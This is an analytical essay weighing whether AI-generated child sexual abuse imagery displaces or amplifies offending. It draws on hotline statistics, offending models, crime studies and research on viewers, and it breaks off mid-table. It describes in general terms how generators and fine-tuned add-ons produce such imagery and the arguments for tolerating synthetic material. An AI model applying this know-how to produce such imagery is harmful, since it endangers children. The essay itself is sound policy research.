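# Synthetic child sexual abuse imagery: does it displace or amplify harm, and what can model safeguards achieve?

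## What synthetic abuse imagery is and how much of it has been found

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video showing the sexual abuse or sexual exploitation of a person under 18. Until a few years ago, nearly all realistic CSAM was made by photographing or filming a real child. Generative AI, meaning programs that produce new pictures, video, sound or text on request, made it possible to create such material without a camera. AI-CSAM is CSAM made or altered with such a program, whether or not a real child is recognisable in it.

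People disagree about whether synthetic imagery reduces or increases abuse. Displacement is the claim that some people who would otherwise seek out real CSAM or commit contact offences (sexual abuse of a child in person) settle for synthetic imagery made without a victim, so fewer children are abused. Amplification is the claim that synthetic imagery increases offending by drawing in new users or moving existing users to worse acts. On this view, it creates or strengthens a sexual interest that some viewers go on to pursue with real material or real children. Both could be true of different people at the same time, in which case the overall effect depends on the balance between them.

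The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds CSAM online and gets it taken down, firmly holds that synthetic imagery amplifies harm. *Harm without limits* (2026), its latest report on AI, asserts that AI-CSAM fuels sexual interest in children and raises the risk of contact offending. The report rests mainly on the expertise of the hotline's staff, who know the files better than almost anyone. But they study the files, and the dispute is about the people who make and view them, so the IWF is a strong source on what is in circulation but a much weaker one on what viewers do next.

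### Three kinds of imagery

Fully synthetic imagery depicts no identifiable real child. The displacement claim is strongest for this kind of imagery, because nobody photographed or abused a child to make that particular picture.

Altered imagery depicts a real child. Someone edits an ordinary photograph, such as a school portrait, or uses a model to reproduce the child's likeness in a scene that never took place. This category includes images made with "nudify" apps, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. The child may never have been abused before, but the imagery harms them regardless of what its viewers later do.

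Another category is imagery derived from existing abuse material. Someone edits a file that records a real crime, or trains a model on pictures of a known victim to produce new ones. This is also altered imagery, since it depicts a real child, but it deserves separate treatment because the maker must first obtain real CSAM. That requirement complicates any argument that such imagery replaces real CSAM.

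These categories are hard to separate in practice. An image that shows no identifiable child can still come from a model trained on photographs of real children. According to the IWF, its experts can often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the event never happened. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) relays a recommendation from Childlight, a child-safety research institute, that reporting bodies separate fully synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children, and material that mixes real and synthetic elements. The headline totals for 2025 combine all three, which is a problem because the displacement claim is much more plausible for some kinds than for others.

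### How an image generator makes a picture

A text-to-image model learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures which shapes, colours, textures and objects tend to go with which words. When a user types a request (a "prompt"), the software breaks the text into small pieces called tokens, which the model relates to the visual concepts it has learned. Many generators then start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the text, until a picture emerges. Video generators extend this method across many frames.

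The model composes a new image rather than retrieving a stored photograph. It has learned concepts separately enough to combine them in ways its training pictures never showed. For example, a generator trained on many pictures of horses and of astronauts can draw an astronaut riding a horse. The IWF points out that a model can likewise combine the concepts of a child and of sexual activity into CSAM unless effective safeguards stop it. A model may therefore be able to produce AI-CSAM even if its training data contained no CSAM.

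Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples to change what it produces. Companies use it for harmless purposes, such as getting a model to draw in a house style, but it is also one of the main routes to imagery derived from abuse material. It costs far less than training a model from scratch. In one common form, the user leaves the original model unchanged and trains only a small add-on, which then circulates as a separate file. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 such custom models on offer on a single dark-web forum, some of them trained to reproduce identified victims.

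Who can control this imagery depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can refuse a request, check the picture before the user sees it, keep a log and close the account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights (the numbers set by training) and run the model on their own machine. The developer doesn't see what that copy makes and cannot recall it. Many services fall between these two cases, because a third party can build a website or app around an open-weight model. Requests then pass through a server, but its operator may not want to check them. Some nudify apps and "companion" chatbot sites are businesses of this general type, where the operator could apply controls but the model's developer could not.

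### What the IWF found in 2025

The IWF's main count covers realistic images. UK law treats an AI image that nobody could tell from a photograph as if it were one. Cartoons, drawings and obviously computer-made pictures are also illegal, but under a separate offence covering "prohibited images". The IWF counts these separately and recorded 82 AI-made ones in 2025.

The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, up 14 per cent on the year before. The breakdown in the table shows a much bigger change than this total does. The 2025 figures and the 2024 counts of reports and videos come from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* and its companion pages. The other two 2024 entries were calculated by subtraction from the hotline's two-year total of 15,036.

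| Realistic AI-CSAM | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 193 | 491 |
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 |

So the whole increase came from video. Still images fell by about a third, which press coverage of a "record high" mostly left out. Reports rose by 154 per cent, so the average report led to fewer items, roughly 16 compared with 36 a year earlier.

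Some of the shift to video is probably real. Several open-weight video models came out in 2025, and the IWF says its analysts had the impression that makers were switching from stills, though the hotline does not record this. The number of stills then rose again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026), which relays a Guardian story, gives 6,310 realistic AI images for the first half of 2026, 40 per cent more than in all of 2025. (That comparison uses 4,512 for 2025, slightly below the 4,586 in the annual report.) Because the count fell by a third and then passed a full year's total in six months, any trend drawn from it is uncertain.

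AI-CSAM is still a small part of what the hotline handles. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that AI-generated material made up 1 per cent of the 449,298 images the IWF recorded as CSAM in 2025 and about 5 per cent of the 63,682 criminal videos. Realistic AI imagery appeared in 491 of the 311,610 confirmed reports, or about 0.16 per cent.

The AI videos were also more severe on average. The hotline placed 65 per cent of them in Category A, the most serious of three legal categories, compared with 43 per cent of its other criminal videos. These figures cover only the files that analysts came across, and cannot be used to determine whether the people who made the videos had moved on from milder material or had always wanted the severe kind and could now produce it.

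### What a hotline count measures

An IWF report usually covers one web address. The IWF's *Types of Reports* explains that each address may hold a single image or thousands, so the number of reports is a poor guide to the number of files. Reports come from the public, companies, police, children who ask for help with pictures of themselves, and the hotline's own searches. Those searches strongly affect the counts. The IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* lists 17 analysts who search for material, answer public reports and watch for new trends. If they spend a month on sites that specialise in AI video, the count of AI videos goes up. A hotline with twice the staff would very likely find more, even if the amount of material online stayed the same.

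The item counts measure files, not children, makers or viewings. The hotline takes a digital fingerprint of each file it assesses, so it need not assess identical copies again. But some makers produce large sets of pictures showing the same child, and each picture adds one to the total. A video also adds one, whether it lasts a few seconds or more than an hour.

They can also miss a lot. A picture that someone generates at home and never uploads will not reach a hotline. If analysts often identify synthetic images by recognising the victim, a convincing picture of a child who doesn't exist is the hardest to spot, and some of these may be among the 99 per cent of stills that the IWF counts as ordinary CSAM. Better generators would make this worse, so the measured AI share could lag behind the true share.

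IWF (2026), in the summary of its annual report, warns that its findings "should not be interpreted as a measure of global prevalence". They do show that at least 8,029 distinct realistic items were online and findable in 2025, and that realistic video went from rare to a regular part of the hotline's work within a year.

The AI-CSAM figures do not settle whether synthetic material displaces or amplifies harm. Confirmed reports of all kinds rose by 7 per cent in 2025, while AI-CSAM was also rising, but both sets of figures depend on where analysts searched. The overall rise is therefore weak evidence either that synthetic material amplifies harm or that the total would have risen faster without it.

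### The American report totals

The other widely used numbers come from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. Its CyberTipline takes reports from the public and from online companies, which US law requires to report apparent CSAM once they know of it. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025. The 2025 total includes reports from companies scanning their own training data. An older figure of 1.5 million for 2025, from NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), is still sometimes cited, but 1.1 million of those reports came from training-data scans at Amazon, which has since withdrawn nearly all of its scan reports as false alarms.

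Even the lower total is a poor guide to how much AI-CSAM exists. In NCMEC's breakdown, only a little over 7,000 of the 400,000 reports, less than 2 per cent, concern users who generated or possessed AI-CSAM. Another 30,000 or so concern attempts to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt, but the breakdown does not show how many succeeded. More than 145,000 involve someone using an AI tool to "engage or alter" a CSAM file without any text prompt, a category broad enough to cover quite different acts. In more than 200,000 cases, about half of the total, NCMEC could not tell how AI was involved. EconoTimes also notes that the reports are tips, so their number is not a count of victims or images.

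The jump from 67,000 to 400,000 partly reflects who reports and how. Since October 2023, the reporting form has had a box for flagging AI-generated files, but few companies seem to use it. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 of the images and videos they received as AI-generated, while companies had flagged just over 11,000.

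## How displacement and amplification would each work

Displacement and amplification are both claims about what people would have done without an image generator, and each covers several causal explanations that can be true or false independently. Displacement could occur if viewers chose synthetic imagery over something worse, or if abusing real children became unprofitable. Amplification could occur through new users, growing tolerance, approving communities, or beliefs that excuse abuse.

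### Two routes to displacement

Synthetic imagery can displace harm only if the viewer would otherwise have viewed real CSAM or committed a contact offence. The imagery must satisfy the same want, and the change must last. The viewer must also use it instead of the alternative, so adding synthetic pictures to a collection of real ones does not count as displacement.

The benefit of displacement also depends on what the viewer gives up. Someone who stops viewing real CSAM spares its victims one more viewer and slightly reduces demand for new material, while someone who refrains from a contact offence directly spares a child from abuse. Evidence of one is not evidence of the other, because a person who stops downloading real files may never have been likely to abuse a child in person.

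The market route would work by weakening the incentive to abuse children in order to sell the recordings. If buyers cannot tell synthetic files from real ones, or don't care, a seller can generate the product cheaply and without a victim who might later identify them. The US Supreme Court used a version of this argument in 2002. The argument applies only to abuse committed for money. Someone who abuses a child for their own gratification and films it will not stop because the price has fallen. The route also depends on buyers accepting the substitute. If some of them will pay extra for proof that a recording is real, cheap imitations could make that proof more valuable.

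Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, read the commercial evidence the other way. They argue that the trade in ready-made synthetic images, custom orders and specially trained models entrenches exploitation. But the trade would thrive under either account. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether production of real material for sale fell or rose as the synthetic trade grew, and the cases in the paper don't show that.

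### Four routes to amplification

Some people stay away from real CSAM because it is illegal or because they know that a child was hurt. Synthetic imagery can seem to remove both reasons. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe two kinds of new viewer: people who drift from legal adult pornography towards more taboo material, and people with a long-standing sexual interest in children whose moral beliefs or fear of the law had held them back. They cite a UK survey in which 40 per cent of adults either thought AI-CSAM was legal or were unsure. Christensen and Vickery (2023), in *The Characteristics of Virtual Child Sexual Abuse Material Offenders*, cite an older survey in which 22 per cent of participants agreed that virtual material should not be illegal, compared with 7 per cent for CSAM in general. These figures make it plausible that synthetic imagery draws in new viewers, but they measure opinions,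 and most people who are unsure of the law have no wish to view such images. Christensen and Vickery also found press reports of offenders who said they hadn't known the material was illegal, but defendants have good reason to say this.

Tolerance means that a user needs stronger or newer material to get the same effect. Christensen, Moritz and Pearson (2021), in *Psychological perspectives of virtual child sexual abuse material*, argue that virtual material does not prevent offending and "can instead act as a progressive addiction". Their argument is theoretical and based on what psychologists know about users of real CSAM. Ó Ciardha and colleagues add that with a generator, users are no longer limited to what someone has already recorded. That worry is reasonable, but the same fact can support displacement, because a user with growing tolerance has less need to look elsewhere if a generator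 can always supply something new. Tolerance would amplify harm only if synthetic imagery eventually stopped being enough and the user turned to real material or real children.

Online communities could have an effect of their own. Steel, Newman and colleagues, in *Lawless space theory for online child sexual exploitation material offending*, argue that offenders choose online environments that suit their sexual needs and are practical to use, and that these environments then shape later behaviour and reinforce distorted beliefs. Nemcová, Schreier and colleagues (2026), in *Identity under threat*, summarise similar recent work, in which habituation, a sense of anonymity and encouragement from others make it easier to continue. How far this applies to synthetic imagery depends on how people get it. Someone who collects it from a forum meets people who approve, while someone who runs an open-weight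 model alone at home may have nobody to encourage them, but also nobody who might notice and intervene.

Finally, synthetic imagery could amplify harm through its users' beliefs. Research on CSAM users suggests that many play down the harm rather than openly endorse abuse. A user can easily believe that nobody was hurt by a fully synthetic picture, and that may be close to true. The belief would amplify harm if it spread to real images or real children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues think it can, but they concede that there is little evidence of a direct link between such beliefs and the risk of offending.

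### What Seto's model implies

The arguments for displacement and amplification draw on the same account of why people commit sexual offences. *The Motivation-Facilitation Model of Sexual Offending* (Seto, 2019) explains an offence as the combined result of motivation, facilitation and opportunity.

Motivation is what makes a person want to offend. Seto, a Canadian psychologist, lists three main kinds. One is a paraphilia, an intense and recurrent sexual interest in something unusual, such as paedophilia (sexual interest in prepubescent children). The others are a high sex drive and intense mating effort, which means putting a lot of energy into finding new partners. Facilitation is whatever overcomes a person's inhibitions, including lasting traits such as poor self-control and an antisocial personality, and temporary states such as drunkenness, anger or low mood. Opportunity means access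 to a potential victim without anyone nearby who would step in.

The model could explain why many people who view CSAM have no known contact offences even though they are likely to have a sexual interest in children. On average, they are less antisocial than contact offenders and have less access to children. Seto interprets this to mean that they have enough self-control to refrain from contact offences but not from viewing images. He also warns that the model's causal claims are based largely on correlations.

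*Fantasy Sexual Material Use by People with Attractions to Children* (Lievesley, Harper and colleagues, 2023) applies the model to fictional sexual material: stories, drawings, dolls or computer-made images that people use for arousal and that record no real event. It finds that the model is consistent with both displacement and amplification. Such material could give release, lower the motivation to seek out a child, and spare people the strain of suppressing their attraction. It could also heighten arousal and, over time, encourage permissive beliefs, raising both motivation and facilitation. People attracted to children have also given researchers mixed accounts. Some say they abstain from masturbation to manage their risk, while others say they use fantasy to avoid CSAM.

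Displacement requires synthetic imagery to reduce motivation more than it weakens inhibitions. Amplification requires it to increase motivation or weaken inhibitions in people who will also have an opportunity to offend. Averages may mislead here because, in the review *High Risk Sexual Fantasies and Sexual Offending* (Rossegger, Bartels and colleagues, 2021), the link between sexual fantasising and offending depends on how arousing the fantasy is, on personality traits such as psychopathy, and on whether the person already holds beliefs that support offending. Repeated fantasising may strengthen the motivation to act, but it would be most dangerous in people who already have the other risk factors.

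Under this model, both displacement and amplification would also be limited. Seto reads the evidence as showing that paedophilia comes before offending and that learning does not explain paedophilia. If he is right, synthetic imagery would seldom create a sexual interest in children, and would mostly affect people who already have one or who have other motives, such as a high sex drive. Seto also estimates that only 50 to 60 per cent of people who sexually offend against children are paedophilic, so an outlet designed for paedophilic interests would probably do little to reduce offending by the rest.

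Selection may also limit displacement. The people most willing to confine themselves to a permitted substitute are probably careful and law-abiding, and in Seto's terms they were already unlikely to commit a contact offence. A substitute could prevent more offences among impulsive and antisocial people, but they are less likely to stick to it. The same reasoning makes new users less of a concern, since those drawn in only because the material seems legal probably start at low risk, though there could be very many of them.

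Seto notes that all the motivations in his model are sexual, so it cannot help predict how someone who abuses children to sell the imagery would respond when its price drops.

### The argument that no child is involved

The philosophical case for tolerating some synthetic material predates current image generators. In *Pedophilia and Computer-Generated Child Pornography* (2018), the University of Oslo philosophers Moen and Sterri argue that adult sexual contact with children is wrong because it exposes them to a high risk of serious harm. On this account, making a computer-generated picture that depicts no real person does not expose any child to that risk, so if using such a picture is wrong, it must be wrong for a different reason.

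One objection Moen and Sterri consider is that enjoying the material shows disrespect for children and so a bad character. They reply that people do not choose to be attracted to children, and that a person who uses a substitute to leave real children alone is showing concern for them. This reply defends only people with that aim, not those who use the material out of curiosity or who also view real CSAM.

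The other possibility is that the material triggers real offending, which is the amplification claim. On this point they cite crime statistics from countries where pornography became easier to get and a follow-up study of men charged with possessing CSAM, and conclude that access to substitutes most likely reduces abuse. That is a strong conclusion for the evidence they had, because none of those studies tested computer-generated imagery, and the authors say only that some generalisation "seems likely". A footnote also mentions a Norwegian study which found that the spread of broadband may have increased sexual crime, including crime against children.

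Their policy proposal is more cautious than that conclusion. They want computer-made material to be legal in some form, but not sold over the counter, and suggest that governments experiment with ways to regulate it. One option is to give access to people who register with a psychiatrist, though Moen and Sterri worry that many would be too afraid to register.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues respond that AI-CSAM is not a harmless substitute. Developers trained some widely used models on datasets that contained links to real CSAM. Users often make imagery of identifiable children, including past victims, and teenagers have made sexual images of their classmates. These are strong objections to AI-CSAM as it exists, but they mostly do not address hypothetical material produced without involving any real child, and they do not show whether the imagery makes viewers more or less likely to offend.

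On that question, the reply relies on the amplification routes, and its wording is mostly tentative. It says AI-CSAM "may" open a pathway into offending and "could" erode inhibitions. It nevertheless concludes that the risks appear to substantially outweigh any speculative benefit, without estimating either. Instead, it argues that anyone who calls the material harmless needs extraordinary evidence. There is a decent case for putting the burden of proof there, because children would be harmed if that person turned out to be wrong. But this argument supports caution without showing which effect is larger.

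Near the end they concede that a carefully controlled synthetic material, "distinct from AI CSAM", might help some individuals live without offending. This brings the two papers closer than their conclusions suggest. The material could not depict real children or be built from representations of them. They leave open whether it would help by meeting sexual needs or needs for closeness.

### The comparison with drug substitution

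Supporters of the displacement claim sometimes compare synthetic imagery with supervised treatment for addiction. A doctor prescribes methadone, a long-acting opioid, to someone dependent on heroin. A steady dose holds off withdrawal, so the patient no longer has to buy heroin. Early in treatment, staff often watch the patient take the dose, and urine tests show whether the patient is still using heroin.

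Ó Ciardha and colleagues object that AI-CSAM has none of these controls. People can use it in private and copy it without limit. This seems to be a sound objection to calling freely available AI-CSAM harm reduction, but it has less force against a scheme run through psychiatrists. Moen and Sterri suspect that such a scheme would be too strict to reach most of the people it is meant for. Any loosening of the scheme would make the objection apply again.

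The comparison has other weaknesses. Methadone works because it acts on the same receptors as heroin, and doctors know roughly what a given dose will do. Nobody knows whether a given amount of sexual imagery satisfies a desire or feeds it, which is the point in dispute. Methadone clinics can also use urine tests to detect heroin use, but no such test can show whether a patient has viewed real CSAM or abused a child, so a clinic would depend heavily on what its patients admitted. Leaked files can also circulate for years, unlike a leaked dose of methadone, which can be taken only once.

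Lievesley and colleagues suggest a study that would add fictional material to an existing treatment programme for people with offence-related sexual thoughts, then measure whether deviant fantasising and sexual preoccupation increase or decrease. When they wrote, nobody had tested the effects of any such material in treatment. A good result would be useful to clinicians, but it would not show that unsupervised access is safe, because the participants would be supervised.

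### Counting offences averted and added

Suppose that synthetic imagery makes some people less dangerous and others more so. The effect on contact offences is then a subtraction:

net change = offences added − offences averted

In this example with invented numbers, 1,000 existing CSAM users each have a 2 per cent chance of committing a contact offence in a given year, and synthetic imagery cuts this to 1 per cent. Counting one offence per offender, the expected total falls from 20 to 10 a year. Meanwhile, 5,000 people who would never have viewed CSAM start to use synthetic imagery, and their yearly risk rises from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. Their expected total rises from 5 to 15.

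The expected number of offences is 25 both before and after, although the imagery changed the risk of all 6,000 people. Someone who looked only at the yearly total would conclude that the imagery had no effect. A therapist whose patients were among the 1,000 would correctly report displacement in those cases, while a police officer investigating the 5,000 would correctly report amplification.

Small changes to the assumptions tip the result either way:

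| Invented scenario | Averted | Added | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10,000 new users instead of 5,000 | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| New users' risk rises only to 0.2 per cent | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| 100 of the 1,000 existing users get worse, from 2 to 6 per cent | 9 | 14 | +5 |

In the last row, nine out of ten existing users still become less likely to offend, and existing users as a group still commit fewer offences than before. But the total rises, because the drop in their offences is now smaller than the number new users commit.

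The break-even point is the fall in risk per existing user divided by the rise in risk per new user. In the starting case this is 1 percentage point divided by 0.2, or five new users for every existing one. How likely that ratio is depends on the size of the groups. *Distinguishing Pedohebephebophilic Actors and Non-Actors*, a meta-analysis, cites a figure of 2.4 per cent for CSAM use from population surveys in both Germany and Czechia. If all of those users responded as in the example, new users would have to make up 12 per cent of the population to cancel the benefit, which seems unlikely. If only one existing user in ten responded, 1.2 per cent would be enough. These percentages depend on the invented risks, but they show that the outcome depends heavily on the share of existing users who switch.

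Nobody has measured that share, how much synthetic imagery changes an existing or new user's risk, or how many new users there are. The number of people who might be susceptible is also uncertain. In a German sample described in *The Propensity for Deviant Sexual Behavior in the General Population*, 6 per cent of men reported some likelihood of having sex with a child, but the sample had only 206 men, so the figure comes from about a dozen people.

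Even a perfect count of new users would include some people whose first contact with this material is synthetic but who would otherwise have found real CSAM. These people are cases of displacement. Telling them apart from other new users requires knowing what each person would have done without image generators.

If the market route works, the averted offences in the sum should also include those that producers no longer commit. Changes in the viewing of real CSAM should be counted separately, because there is no agreed way to weigh them against contact offences. Any release would come quickly, while tolerance and changes in belief might take years to develop, so a one-year study could find displacement in a group that would show amplification after ten years.

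## Indirect evidence from pornography statistics and from people who view real abuse images

Nobody has measured how synthetic imagery changes a person's risk of offending, so both sides rely on older research. Supporters of displacement often cite crime statistics from countries where pornography suddenly became easy to get, as Moen and Sterri did. Supporters of amplification tend to cite studies of people who view real CSAM, a fair number of whom have also abused children or tried to contact them. None of this research was about synthetic imagery, and much of it is hard to interpret even as evidence about pornography or real CSAM.

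### Czech sex crime after 1989

Czechoslovakia's communist government banned all pornography, and courts could punish people even over nude pictures. Enforcement loosened sharply after the regime fell in late 1989. By 1995, one publisher was selling more than 4 million pornographic magazines a year, and the share of Czech households with internet access rose from under 6 per cent in 2001 to about 30 per cent in 2007. Possessing CSAM was legal throughout those years, which makes the Czech case unusually relevant. If access to sexual images of children led many people to abuse them, recorded abuse should have risen.

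Recorded child sexual abuse dropped sharply right after the change, rose to peaks in 1995 and 1998, and then fell again. Recorded rapes increased briefly, then returned to between 500 and 750 a year, the same range as under communism, although the number of men aged 15 to 64 had grown. Indecent exposure and peeping became less common. Robberies and non-sexual murders rose steeply over the same period, so the fall in sex offences was not part of a general fall in crime.

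Recorded child sexual abuse had been falling since the early 1970s, when pornography was still banned, so its average after 1989 would probably have been lower than its average before even if the ban had stayed in place. Stronger evidence for displacement would be a faster decline after 1989. The sharp initial drop suggests that the decline did speed up, but the rebound in the 1990s makes this much less clear.

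Changes in law and policing also affected the figures. The interior ministry's records link the late-1990s rise to a campaign against child prostitution. From 2000, the law counted more acts as rape, and new victim-support groups and police training probably made people more willing to report. These changes would mostly have raised the recorded numbers, which makes the long-term fall harder to dismiss. But the end of a dictatorship also changed incomes, family life and travel at the same time, and a before-and-after comparison in one country cannot separate the effect of pornography from the effects of other changes. Denmark and Japan also had lower recorded child sexual abuse when CSAM was openly available, which makes coincidence less likely, but those comparisons have much the same weakness.

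Even if pornography caused the fall, it may have been adult pornography. Czech research suggests that a substantial share of child sexual abuse is committed by people with no particular sexual interest in children, who abuse a child as a substitute for an adult partner. Seto's estimate that 40 to 50 per cent of people who sexually offend against children are not paedophilic is consistent with this. For these offenders, legal adult material could have been the outlet, and they would have little use for synthetic images of children. The crime statistics can't show which kind of pornography mattered, because they give no ages for offenders or victims and nobody measured how much CSAM Czechs were viewing.

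### Broadband in Norway and Germany

Economists have since found better comparisons. Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues (2013), in *Broadband Internet*, studied a public programme that installed broadband access points across Norway between 2000 and 2008. Because funding was limited, some places got fast internet years before others, for reasons that plausibly had little to do with crime. The researchers used the rollout as an instrumental variable, to separate the effect of internet use from differences in who lived in each place. They found that internet use substantially increased reports, charges and convictions for rape and other sex crimes.

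The internet could have this effect by making victims more likely to report, by helping offenders and potential victims meet, or by making some people more inclined to offend. Bhuller and colleagues checked reporting behaviour and police investigations and found no sign that reporting explained the increase. They concluded that the internet made some people more inclined to offend, "possibly" because they watched more pornography. The link to pornography is a guess, because the study's evidence covers internet use and crime, and people with broadband do many other things online.

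It is also unclear whether the Norwegian result applies to children. Moen and Sterri describe it as including crimes against children. Nolte (2017), in *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder*, says the same study found an increase mainly in rape and no effect on child abuse. If Nolte is right, the study gives reason to worry about the internet's effect on rape but provides little evidence about CSAM.

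Nolte's own study covers western Germany, where early broadband ran over copper telephone wires. Engineers had chosen the sites of the local telephone exchanges in the 1960s, and broadband did not work more than 4,200 metres from one. Two similar villages connected to the same exchange could therefore have very different access if one was slightly further away. Nolte compared how recorded crime changed in such places between 1996–1999, before broadband, and 2005–2008. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of households with broadband available was associated with 0.59 fewer recorded cases of child sexual abuse per 10,000 inhabitants.

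That estimate is far too large to take literally. The average in the wider sample was only about one case per 10,000, so 10 more percentage points of coverage would have eliminated more than half of recorded abuse. Coverage rose from zero to about 84 per cent, while recorded child sexual abuse rose slightly, from 0.96 to 1.05 cases per 10,000. The estimate applies to small municipalities near the distance limit and need not hold elsewhere, but an effect this large cannot have occurred everywhere. It is also very imprecise, as Nolte's standard error implies a 95 per cent range from 0.02 to about 1.2 fewer cases. Simpler comparisons that ignored the distance limit showed no relationship. The estimate for rape was close to zero, but so imprecise that a large change in either direction is possible.

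Nolte attributes the fall in child abuse to what people viewed. Recorded cases of illegal pornography also rose after broadband arrived, and the fall in abuse seemed to come from potential offenders connected to the child's family. *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime Offenses* (Diegmann, 2019), a later version by the same author, again finds substitution and rules out changes in reporting or in how offenders and victims meet. But this is reasoning by elimination, and time spent gaming or chatting to adults online could also keep someone from abusing a child. A study of broadband coverage can't easily separate that effect from the effect of watching pornography.

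Even if the German result is right and the material did replace abuse, some of it was probably real CSAM, given the rise in illegal pornography cases. The children in those images mostly lived elsewhere, so the crime figures for a German village would show fewer local victims but omit the abuse of these children.

Nolte cites work by Kendall that found rape fell in the United States as internet access spread. So the internet seems to have increased rape in Norway, reduced it in the United States and had no detectable effect in Germany. This pattern would be odd if pornography had a strong, consistent effect on sex crime. The effect is more likely to be small or to depend heavily on local conditions, so neither side should put much weight on a single country.

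### Contact offences among people caught with CSAM

Studies of individuals avoid some of these problems because they look at people known to have viewed CSAM. Most estimate how many of these people have also committed a contact offence. In a 2011 meta-analysis by Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, 12 per cent of CSAM offenders had an official record of a contact offence against a child, while 55 per cent admitted to one in the studies that used self-reports. Insoll, Ovaska and colleagues, in *Risk Factors for Child Sexual Abuse Material Users Contacting Children Online*, cite both figures and note that estimates from individual studies range from 1 to 85 per cent.

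Much of the gap comes from how researchers count offences. Police never learn about much of the sexual abuse of children, so official records give a minimum. Endrass and colleagues (2009), whose 1 per cent is the bottom of the range, studied Swiss men caught with CSAM. Most had no previous conviction for a contact offence, and the researchers concluded that viewing CSAM is not on its own a risk factor for committing one. This conclusion goes further than the records can support, because men with no conviction may have committed offences that were never detected.

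The 85 per cent figure comes from Bourke and Hernandez (2009), who studied men in a treatment programme at a US federal prison. Critics object that such programmes treat disclosure as progress, which gives participants a reason to admit to offences and perhaps to invent some. Seto, Hanson and Babchishin also accepted that some self-reported offences may be false confessions. Others argue that men in treatment have finally stopped lying. But even if every confession was true, prisoners who enter treatment are not typical of everyone who views CSAM, so the figure is not a sound estimate for that wider group.

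All of these figures are about past offences, so they don't establish that viewing came before abuse, as the amplification claim requires. Insoll and colleagues cite earlier research in which some people began using CSAM only after they had abused a child, so viewing can't have caused their first offence. Samples of known offenders will also contain too many people who both viewed CSAM and abused a child, because police investigating someone for abuse often search his devices and find CSAM, whereas a man who only views images at home may never come to their attention.

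Studies of reoffending at least establish the order of events, because they follow people after the police have caught them with CSAM. *Predictive Ability of the Sexual Child Molestation Risk Assessment (SChiMRA+)* (McMahan, Luke and colleagues, 2026) cites five-year reoffending rates of 1.4 per cent for a contact offence and 4.8 per cent for another CSAM offence among people whose only known offences involved CSAM. (It also gives 3.9 per cent for sexual reoffending overall, which cannot be the total for the same group, so these numbers are approximate.) The paper also cites Ahmad, Kelty and colleagues' 2025 review of 32 studies, which put crossover among CSAM offenders at between 0.8 and 12 per cent, with higher rates among people caught soliciting children online.

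The true rates are presumably higher, because some offending goes undetected. In the 2011 meta-analysis, self-reports gave about four and a half times as many contact offenders as official records did. If the same ratio applied here, 1.4 per cent would become roughly 6 per cent. This adjustment is very rough, since the two figures come from different samples. Even at 6 per cent, more than nine in ten people would have no new contact offence in five years.

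That is decent evidence against the strongest version of amplification, in which viewing normally leads to abuse. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that viewing increases a risk that is fairly low to begin with. These people had all been caught, and arrest, supervision and treatment may have lowered their rate of abuse. To know whether viewing had raised their risk, you would need the rate for similar people with the same sexual interests who had never viewed CSAM. The 1.4 per cent would suggest amplification if that rate was 0.5 per cent, but displacement if it was 3 per cent.

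### Viewers followed from week to week

McMahan and colleagues' own data come closer to showing how motivation and behaviour are related over time. The data come from two Swedish-run trials of treatments meant to reduce sexual behaviour towards children. One trial tested online cognitive behavioural therapy with 160 anonymous CSAM viewers, most of them recruited on the dark web. Every week, participants rated how likely they would be to view CSAM, socialise with a child or interact sexually with a child if they could do so easily and undetected. They also reported what they had done in the previous seven days.

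A stronger wish to view CSAM predicted more viewing, both in the same week and in the next. It did not predict sexual contact with children or socialising with them for sexual reasons. McMahan and colleagues see this as consistent with research in which people who only view CSAM are at lower risk of contact offending. But in this group, even the wish for sexual contact did not predict sexual contact, because so few participants reported any, so the study would probably have missed a subtler link too. The analysis also tested whether a wish to do something predicted doing it, not whether viewing in one week made contact more likely in the next.

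Unlike nearly all other research on viewers, the trial randomly assigned people to therapy or a placebo, and the therapy reduced their viewing. Researchers could in principle check whether contact offending fell as well, but it was too rare in this trial to compare. Even if both had fallen, that would not show that one had caused the other, because a therapy that teaches people to manage their urges could reduce each separately.

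*Child Sexual Abuse Material Users on the Darknet* (Lätth, Joleby and colleagues, 2025) describes the same 160 people in more detail. About 85 per cent reported a sexual interest in prepubescent children, and 74 per cent scored above the cut-off for hypersexuality, meaning sexual urges or behaviour that are hard to control. Only four had a conviction for a contact sexual offence. The 85 per cent is partly a result of recruitment, since the researchers advertised mainly in forums about sexual interest in children. Still, it points to the most obvious alternative to both displacement and amplification, which is that a strong sexual interest in children could lead someone both to view CSAM and to approach children. The two would then go together even if neither affected the other. Seto's model would predict this, since it treats such an interest as a motive for both.

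### What dark web searchers reported

The most frequently quoted number in this area comes from the survey by Insoll and colleagues. Between May and October 2021, people who looked for CSAM on certain dark web search engines got an invitation to an anonymous questionnaire instead of results. Among the 1,546 respondents in the analysis, 42 per cent said they had sought direct contact with children online after viewing CSAM. This figure includes anyone who had done so even rarely:

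| How often they sought contact after viewing | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Never | 58.2% |
| Rarely | 19.2% |
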